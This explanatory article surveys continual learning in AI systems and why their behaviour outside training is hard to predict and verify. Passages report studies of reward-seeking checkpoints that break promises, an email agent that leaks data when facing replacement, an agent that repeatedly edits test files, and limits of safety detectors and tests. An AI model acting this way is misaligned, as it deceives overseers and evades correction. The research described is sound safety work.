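# Continual learning in AI systems and the difficulty of predicting behaviour in situations not met during training

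## What is continual learning, and which AI systems do it today?

Continual learning is learning after an AI system's release, so that past use changes how the system later behaves. A simple example is a chatbot that recalls in March what its user told it in January. The learning would be more thorough if a model adjusted its weights, the numbers inside it, after each day of use. For years most AI systems did neither, and developers designed their testing methods for systems that don't change after release.

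These systems run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A network's response to an input depends on its weights, the numbers inside it, and a large model has billions of them. To train a network, the developer feeds it examples, measures how far each output falls from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this many times over enormous amounts of text produces a language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning.

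Developers usually train a model, pick a checkpoint, test its abilities and safety, freeze its weights and build it into products. The period of real use that follows is called deployment. If the company wants a better model, it trains and tests another and releases that one as a new version. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard picture, in which the same input has the same range of possible outputs for every user on every day.

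Verification means showing, by proof or by testing, that a system meets a stated requirement, for instance that a coding assistant never deletes files outside its own project. For large language models it nearly always means testing, so the conclusion is based on a sample of situations and on the version tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in a system's training or tests and the mix it encounters in use. For example, a coding assistant trained mostly on public code encounters distribution shift when a bank uses it on forty-year-old in-house programs.

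### Four levels, from frozen to changing weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where a change is kept after the system makes it. For example, a programmer might correct a coding assistant by telling it that the team's tests must run on a local copy of the database, never on the live one.

If the assistant is frozen, it handles each request separately, so the correction works only when the programmer includes it in the same request as the task. The assistant keeps nothing from earlier requests, so on Tuesday it has no memory of the correction and the programmer has nothing to delete. The company may keep logs, but they don't affect what the assistant does if it never reads them.

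Chat products can retain a correction within a single session. They do this by feeding the conversation so far back into the language model's context window, the text the model takes in before it produces output. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this in-context continual learning. The programmer's correction now lasts all Monday but disappears when the session ends. The programmer could also remove its effect on the assistant's behaviour by deleting the conversation or starting a new one.

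With stored memory, the assistant writes a note about the local database to a file outside the model and reads the file in later sessions. The correction still holds on Tuesday, although the model's weights have not changed. The programmer can edit or delete the note, but that does not undo whatever the assistant built while using it. Things other than notes can also persist, such as scripts. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that wrote a script to fetch contacts ten at a time and stop at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the limit unchanged. Deleting the agent's notes without clearing its home directory would have left the fault in place. Across 1,574 runs, the success rate was 77.2% with scripts that had a fixed limit of this kind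 and 86.7% with scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

At the last level, Monday's correction changes the weights. On Tuesday the assistant uses the local copy without a note to remind it. The lesson is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else the model can do, so no line in any file corresponds to it. The dependable way to remove it is to go back to a checkpoint from before Monday, which also removes everything else the system has learned since. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that both stored memory and weights can be separate for each user or shared by all users. In a shared model, one programmer's correction would also affect teams that had good reason to test on the live database.

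*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents, puts the scheme in one line. Let θ stand for the weights, s for what the system retains outside them, and e for a piece of experience such as a failed test or a user's complaint. Learning is then an update rule U:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

For an assistant with stored memory, U updates the memory s and leaves the weights θ unchanged. For an assistant that learns in its weights, U updates θ and may also update s. In a frozen system, neither θ nor s changes.

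Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition excludes one-off fine-tuning ordered by a customer and new versions released by the provider. Both change the weights after release, but neither is a continuous, automatic adaptation to experience.

### Forgetting, and why developers want continual learning anyway

Learning in the weights can overwrite what a network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. According to the history in *Continual Learning Exam*, research in 1989 showed this in networks that learned one task after another. A network does not keep each skill in a separate set of weights. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce errors on that task, and if the data contain no examples of the old task, training does not measure the damage to it. Language models are exposed to this because developers often fine-tune them on one domain after another, as *Revisiting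 Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes. An assistant that spent a month learning one team's Python might get worse at database queries, or might lose a habit such as asking before it deletes a file.

The three main remedies are to mix stored examples of the old tasks into the new training, to penalise large changes to the weights, and to train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes all three as difficult to scale up for large language models. They also protect old abilities by constraining how the network changes, and a network constrained too tightly learns little. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (learning new ones).

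Plasticity can also fade without any restraint on learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of 5 million to 314 million weights trained on a series of languages and were then tested on how well they could learn Vietnamese, which had been held back. This ability deteriorated in models across the whole size range. Larger models kept it longer, but the delay grew less than in proportion to size, and the loss appeared even when the mix of languages stayed constant. Commercial models are far larger, so it is unclear how soon they would lose plasticity.

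Stored memory doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense, but it can have a similar, milder problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent on twelve rounds of code repair in which families of similar tasks recurred. The researchers kept the agent's stored skills fixed and varied only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that was useful for one family raised or lowered overall performance.

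Developers accept these risks because a fixed system becomes outdated. The clearest figures come from *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), which used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration brought new data while the old ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain from scratch each time. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for language-model agents, whose surroundings also change during deployment. Another motive is to reuse earlier work. An agent can spend a lot of computation working out how a codebase fits together, but later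 tasks often make little use of what it found, as *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) observes.

### What exists in late 2026

Stored memory is now a common feature of AI products. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the memory functions of ChatGPT and Claude, which carry information from one session to the next. Froger and colleagues say that conversation history, files and memory accumulate from task to task in the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex and in the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

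Products whose weights change through use are harder to find and classify. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains models on data from live use. The company deliberately releases each new version, so Cursor would fall outside the definition of Pacchiardi and colleagues. It counts as continual learning here because past use changes later behaviour, which is what matters for predicting the product. In factories, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software, for adapting models to changing production conditions.

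Some research models have edited their own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. They also gave it a programming session in which it could read and replace its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, for example to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked the usual training tools, so every new weight value came from the model's own reasoning and the code it wrote.

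The model's main fault was that it often failed to stop. Many answers ran into the length limit, and in one case the model repeated a single sentence 549 times. In one session it compared its internal activity on answers that finished with its activity on answers that did not. It took the difference as a direction u and weakened that direction by 5% in two weight matrices of an early layer:

W ← W − 0.05 uuᵀW

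Here uuᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along u. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Under a second procedure, the researchers' software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In five of the first eight sessions, the model chose not to submit the edit. The best of the three edits it submitted raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. That edit added 0.5 to one internal setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit. The gain therefore seems to come more from correcting a tendency to run too long than from new mathematical knowledge.

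Smaller models from the same family did badly with the same task and tools. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, then solved nothing in its own tests and withdrew. The 9-billion-weight model also damaged its own weights but submitted the edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

This is still some way from a product that learns on the job. The sessions used practice problems with known answers, whereas a deployed assistant would have only its users' work to learn from. Each session also started from the original weights, so an accepted edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) removes the second limit by having the edited model write the next edit, and keeps each change only if it passes a test hidden from the model. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026)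 applies the method to agents that act in an environment. Again, only the largest of four model sizes, with 27 billion weights, found an edit that held up. Checks of this kind seem to matter for milder forms of self-improvement as well. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that the gains from repeatedly optimising an agent added up only when the process guarded against losing earlier performance.

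### What benchmarks of learning agents measure and find

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for learning than being able to retrieve a past fact: a gain from experience should survive delay and interference, stay open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to tasks the agent has not seen. The main benchmarks of 2026 try to test some of these properties, almost entirely using stored memory or long conversations while the model's weights stay fixed.

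Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built theirs around a comparison. Each system works through a sequence of related problems with its accumulated experience, and then faces the same problems with none. The difference, as a share of the improvement that was still possible, is the normalised gain:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

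A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews with cryptic table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, and an agent that works this out early needs fewer exploratory queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns. This small distribution shift makes some of what the agent has learned wrong. Asawa and colleagues saw systems keep relying on false early conclusions even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

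Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with only the full conversation history in its context window. It gained 18.2% with a notepad for its own notes. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with history alone, 20.2% with a memory product called Mem0, and 8.6% with ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much as history alone. The researchers also split each gain into stability, measured on the first problem after a change of conditions, and plasticity, measured on the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad scored highest on stability, while history alone and Claude Code did best on plasticity. GPT-5.4 with history alone showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

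*Continual Learning Exam* used later models and longer professional assignments. Its 120 tasks come from 89 occupational roles, and each has five levels that an agent must pass in order, with later levels drawing on what it learned in earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after a failure. The scoring is strict, since an agent that fails the first level scores zero for the other four. A pass rate also depends on what a system could do at the start as well as what it learned along the way, so these figures are weaker evidence about learning than the gains that Asawa and colleagues measured.

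Most people who use an assistant for weeks give it one ordinary job after another, rather than puzzles with a hidden pattern. *ContinualSkillBench*, with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, found that working in sequence generally helped, though how much varied greatly between models and domains. Froger and colleagues had agents do up to 40 tasks in one continuous session, using existing tests of office assistance and software repair that developers normally run with a fresh start for every task. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two percentage points of their usual scores. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. In software repair, it also changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times when it did the same tasks separately.

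Behaviour changed even in the models whose average scores stayed about the same. All three wrote 20 to 60% less output per task than in separate runs, and in software repair they inspected fewer files before making their first edit. Their results also became less repeatable. GPT-5.4's average score in software repair changed by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

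## Why is behaviour in new situations hard to predict even when a system never changes?

A frozen system is the easiest to verify, because the version in use is the one the developer tested. But testers can try only a small sample of possible inputs, and it is hard to know how far their results carry over to the rest.

### What a test result covers

Suppose a company tests a coding assistant on 10,000 random requests from its records and finds no failures. This is good evidence about that mix of requests. If the assistant failed on more than 0.03% of them, a clean run of 10,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. It is much weaker evidence about any other mix. Let pₖ be the share of use that falls in situations of kind k, and fₖ the rate at which the system fails in them. Then

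failure rate in use = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

The test estimates this sum using the shares in the test mix. In a frozen system, the failure rates f stay the same as long as the kinds are narrow enough, but the shares p change whenever the users or their work change, and sometimes because of the system's own behaviour.

Take requests about forty-year-old in-house programs, and say they make up 0.01% of the test mix. The assistant fails on half of them and never fails on anything else, so its failure rate on the test mix is 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.005%. The chance that 10,000 random tests show no failure is

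(1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.61

In 37% of such test runs, no request about an old program would come up. If several banks then become customers and requests about old programs rise to 10% of use, the failure rate becomes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is a thousand times higher than before even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system is used mostly on inputs that were rare in that data, its error can be arbitrarily large. Traditional safety engineers avoid this by defining the conditions in which a system will operate, then dividing them into scenarios and analysing the hazards of each. Dietterich notes that no such definition exists for general-purpose AI outside narrow applications. A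 developer who never thought of old programs as a separate kind of situation has no reason to test them deliberately.

Generating unusual test cases automatically works well for ordinary software but poorly for neural networks. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues explain that a tester would need an accurate model of everything the network might encounter, and they consider building one as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the sample of tasks and the proportion of difficult ones also affect both the rankings of agents and decisions about whether to deploy them.

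### Many models fit the same training data

A developer also can't tell from good test results which of many possible models training has produced. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

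D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecast. In the early weeks, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.45 and D = 4 fit those counts equally well, since both give growth of 0.2 a day. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first model, and about 12% in the second. In their simulations, models with the same early fit predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

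A neural network has so many adjustable numbers that many different combinations of them can fit the same training data. In one study, researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

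The team found a similar pattern in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Accuracy varied more between models on a type of camera missing from the training data. For two of the models, the match between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth, so a clinic could not have told them apart by testing them on the familiar cameras.

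Language models show the same effect. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their random seed and found that their predictions agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, deliberately produced a sharper contrast by training two copies of a small language model on documents about different values, one set favouring affordable things and the other American ones. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning examples, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions, a difference nobody could have predicted from the cheese examples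 alone.

Chance can also determine whether a model learns a behaviour at all. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, used it to train small language models in a puzzle world where a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, each training run learned it everywhere or not at all. The odds depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action won, and about 35 such groups gave an even chance of learning it.

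### Skilled behaviour towards the wrong goal

Underspecification can lead a system that acts to keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose, which can be worse than clumsiness. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, in a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Training therefore could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end", because both earned the same reward.

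When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Counting collected coins would have hidden this problem, because an agent can pick up a coin by accident on its way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

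It is also hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted, so it had learned to follow colour over shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues formally that if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, an agent may learn either, and the difference appears only outside the training distribution.

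The closest counterpart in large language models concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do what the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that required choosing between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the job.

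A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a checkpoint from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty therefore came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader as training went on. The researchers had planted these false beliefs in research checkpoints, so the percentages do not measure how often the released o3 would break a promise. Still, the results show that two copies of a model with the same training history can behave very differently because of a belief that ordinary tests would not reveal.

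Behaviour outside training still follows patterns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training. A single score for each object predicted which one an agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, so the most recent training goal was a poor guide by itself, and predicting these choices required the whole training history. Outsiders rarely have that history for a commercial model, and mazes with coloured shapes are far simpler than the situations such a model meets.

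### Easy questions with inconsistent answers

Changes much smaller than moving a coin can also turn success into failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder the text or alter the picture but require the same skill.

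Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The team put every question to each model six times, without tools, and calculated two main scores. Single-try accuracy is the usual benchmark figure. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. For comparison, the last column below gives the single-try score to the power of sixteen, which is what the stricter score would be if every answer had the same independent risk of error.

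| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times | If errors were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it got wrong in only some attempts. The top five models solved at least one question in every family, so lack of ability was rarely the obstacle, but on average they got all sixteen answers right in only 85.8% of families.

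The biggest problem for prediction is that the failures were so isolated. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but a tester who had tried only the other three questions would have found almost no errors.

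Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it labelled 73% as errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little with these. When the team turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision. People showed the opposite pattern of difficulty, doing best on vision and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, so human intuition about what is easy is a poor guide to where these models fail. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a detail that the questioner had changed, or accepted a false premise.

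The team kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had answered incorrectly, so these figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the results do not establish that people are more consistent.

Agents have a similar weakness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability. For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, they measure consistency as (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Counting constant failure as consistent makes sense for prediction, since the user knows not to give the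 agent that task.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When developers cannot foresee every situation, they can try to flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. A detector cannot check directly whether the system's answer to a new input is right, because the correct answer is not yet known. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues describe detectors that use a substitute, such as the network's uncertainty or a measure of how it represents the input internally. The developer calculates this score for inputs the system handles well and uses the results to set an acceptable range. During use, a monitor scores each new input and triggers a fallback, such as an alert to a member of staff, if the score is outside that range.

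Widening the range of requests that a detector treats as familiar reduces false alarms but makes it miss more unfamiliar requests. Suppose 0.01% of requests are about a forty-year-old program, and the detector flags all of these along with 1% of ordinary requests. In 10,000 requests, it would raise about 100 false alarms for one real case. Staff might well ask for a wider range.

A detector's score can also look normal when a situation is new in a way that matters. A network represents its inputs through features that were useful in training, and if none of them responds to a new detail, the score stays the same. A CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only familiar walls, enemies and coins, so a detector could easily treat it as ordinary. Confidence can be unreliable too, since the two eye-disease models diverged on the camera that was new to them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often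 gave wrong answers without expressing doubt. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%.

Developers have to test the detectors as well. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest doing this with artificially altered data, but a detector that catches added blur may still miss a change that nobody thought to simulate. They acknowledge that the limits of these methods are not yet well understood. Dietterich reports major improvements in detectors for images but says no method is guaranteed to catch everything new. He also recommends counting near misses, including hidden ones. For example, an automated car may record that it kept the required two metres from a pedestrian when it did so only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way.

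### How far wider training and larger models help

More varied training makes behaviour outside the training mix more dependable. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that behaviour improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins in any position. However, the researchers already knew that they had to vary the coin's position. CoinRun's levels differed in many other ways, and that variety had not prevented the problem.

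If a model has learned to please its grader, there may be no kind of training variety that would correct it. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model scores well wherever it guesses the grader's preferences correctly, so extra environments give training nothing to penalise. More diversity might even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that diverse reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking because that strategy works in every environment, though this is still a hypothesis.

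Larger models also often do better in new situations, but chance still affects their behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues compared their 50 classifiers with a group of larger ones that had also trained on far more images. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the larger classifiers averaged 52.0% accuracy, compared with 25.9% for the smaller ones, and pairs of them disagreed about half as often. However, their accuracy varied more from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points against 0.2. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, whereas smaller ones never did. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents using larger models were generally more robust to changed conditions but often no more consistent between identical runs.

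A third approach is to teach a model the reasons for the behaviour its developer wants. Li and colleagues tested this with language models acting as a company's email agent. The agent discovered that the company might replace it and had a chance to do harm, such as by leaking confidential data. Li and colleagues first trained the models on documents that explained the intended principles, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. This cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. None of the fine-tuning conversations involved an agent using tools, so the behaviour had carried over to a very different setting.

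OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method. Training on documents about badly behaved AI affected a model mainly in situations similar to those in the documents, and the effect tended to disappear after the model's later training in reasoning. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two teams used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the different results. A developer who wants to rely on the method would have to test for its effect after the rest of training is complete, in the situations that matter.

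## Why does a test of the released version not vouch for the updated one?

A system that keeps learning never finishes training, so the developer cannot run a final test. Users will soon have a different version from the one the developer tested.

A test result applies to one particular set of weights and one stored memory. In the notation used earlier, a test of an assistant on its release day is a test of the pair (θ₀, s₀). This is easy to forget because people refer to models by name. For example, Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, two successive checkpoints of a model called Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). The two checkpoints therefore had different results on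 a test that matters for safety, even though they shared a name.

Each update replaces the tested pair with a new one, (θ₁, s₁), then (θ₂, s₂), and so on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware in every test before release. Some users then object to its refusals. Most of them mean no harm, including security professionals with a legitimate reason and many annoyed developers trying to get their work done. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. The old test result still accurately describes the release-day model, but nobody uses that model any more.

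Two systems that give identical answers today can give different answers after learning the same thing, so a system's current answers don't reveal how it will respond to further training. A network with only two weights is enough to show why.

### Two networks that agree until they learn

Take a network that multiplies its input x by one weight, w₁, and then multiplies the result by another, w₂:

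f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

Network A has both weights set to 1, while network B has w₁ set to 10 and w₂ set to 0.1. Both networks multiply any input by 1, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Now give both networks the same lesson: for the input 1, the correct output is 1.1. Each network outputs 1, which is 0.1 too low. Let the training error be ½(f − y)², where y is the correct output, and let the step size, which controls how far training moves the weights, be 0.1. The correction to each weight is proportional to the other weight, because the other weight determines how much a small change affects the output. For this lesson, one training step gives

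new w₁ = w₁ + 0.01 · w₂

new w₂ = w₂ + 0.01 · w₁

where 0.01 is the step size multiplied by the shortfall.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Slope (w₂ · w₁) before | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ and w₂ after | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Slope after | 1.02 | 2.00 |
| Output for x = 5, before and after | 5 and 5.10 | 5 and 10.00 |

Network A moves a fifth of the way towards the target. Network B overshoots, because its large w₁ causes a large correction to its small w₂. Suppose a safety rule requires the output for the input 5 to stay at or below 6. Both networks satisfy the rule before the lesson, but only A satisfies it afterwards, even though the lesson did not involve that input.

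Smaller steps do not remove the problem. With a step size of 0.001, B's slope would rise only to 1.01, but a network with weights of 100 and 0.01 would still jump to 2.00. Someone who could read the weights would immediately see the difference between these networks.

### The theorem and its proof

The same thing can happen in much larger networks, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove. They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give in response. One pair might be a request for help with making a bomb and an answer containing usable instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden pair:

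f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Their definition of alignment after an update adds a set of training examples V. Let L be the model's error on those examples and α the step size. One training step produces the weights

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest. A model is robustly aligned with respect to V if the updated model still avoids every forbidden pair, whatever the step size. This is a weak requirement in that it covers only one step, but a strict one in that the step can be of any size. Network A would fail it, because the same lesson with a step size above about 0.95 would push its output for the input 5 past 6.

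The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under some technical conditions. It states that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no test based only on a model's answers can establish robust alignment, even with unlimited questions.

The proof extends the trick with 10 and 0.1. It first replaces the model with a simpler network that matches it as closely as desired. The end of this network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are now matrices of weights. Bakman and colleagues then insert an invertible matrix M and its inverse:

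(W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

M and its inverse cancel in the model's output, so every output stays the same, but they still affect training because the correction to each layer depends on the weights in the other. The researchers show that they can choose M so that a single step on V moves the output for a forbidden input to exactly the forbidden value. In the two-weight example, M was the number 10.

That example has only one unit between its layers, and no choice of M could have brought the new slope below 1.02. With two or more units, M can be chosen to produce any output value, so the theorem requires at least two. The network must also make some error on V, since otherwise it has nothing to learn, and its internal representations of the lesson and the forbidden input must overlap slightly. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way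 may grow in proportion to its number of units.

These results show that well-behaved networks can have fragile twins, but they don't measure how common such twins are among the models that companies train.

### One harmless update to a language model

To find out whether language models can have this fault, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained the fragile and the ordinary versions for a single step on harmless examples and compared each version's answers before and after. The examples came from Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and from GSM8K, a collection of maths problems. They had designed the fragile versions around one batch of 32 Alpaca examples, so they also tested a separate Alpaca batch.

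The table shows the percentage of answers that an automated judge rated safe on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests.

| Model | Before | After Alpaca, same batch | After Alpaca, new batch | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
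| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored better than the ordinary one, so a developer using this test to choose between them would have picked the fragile one. After one training step on the original batch, both fragile models gave unsafe answers to roughly half of the harmful requests in two other sets.

The damage extended beyond harmful requests. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% as it began giving false answers, while the ordinary Llama's barely changed. In a privacy test about invented authors, both fragile models revealed none of the protected facts before the update and all of them afterwards. Their general knowledge stayed largely intact, so a routine test of ability would probably not have exposed the fault. Further harmless training did not repair it, and after 200 steps on the new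 Alpaca batch, the fragile Llama still answered only 31.7% of the AdvBench requests safely.

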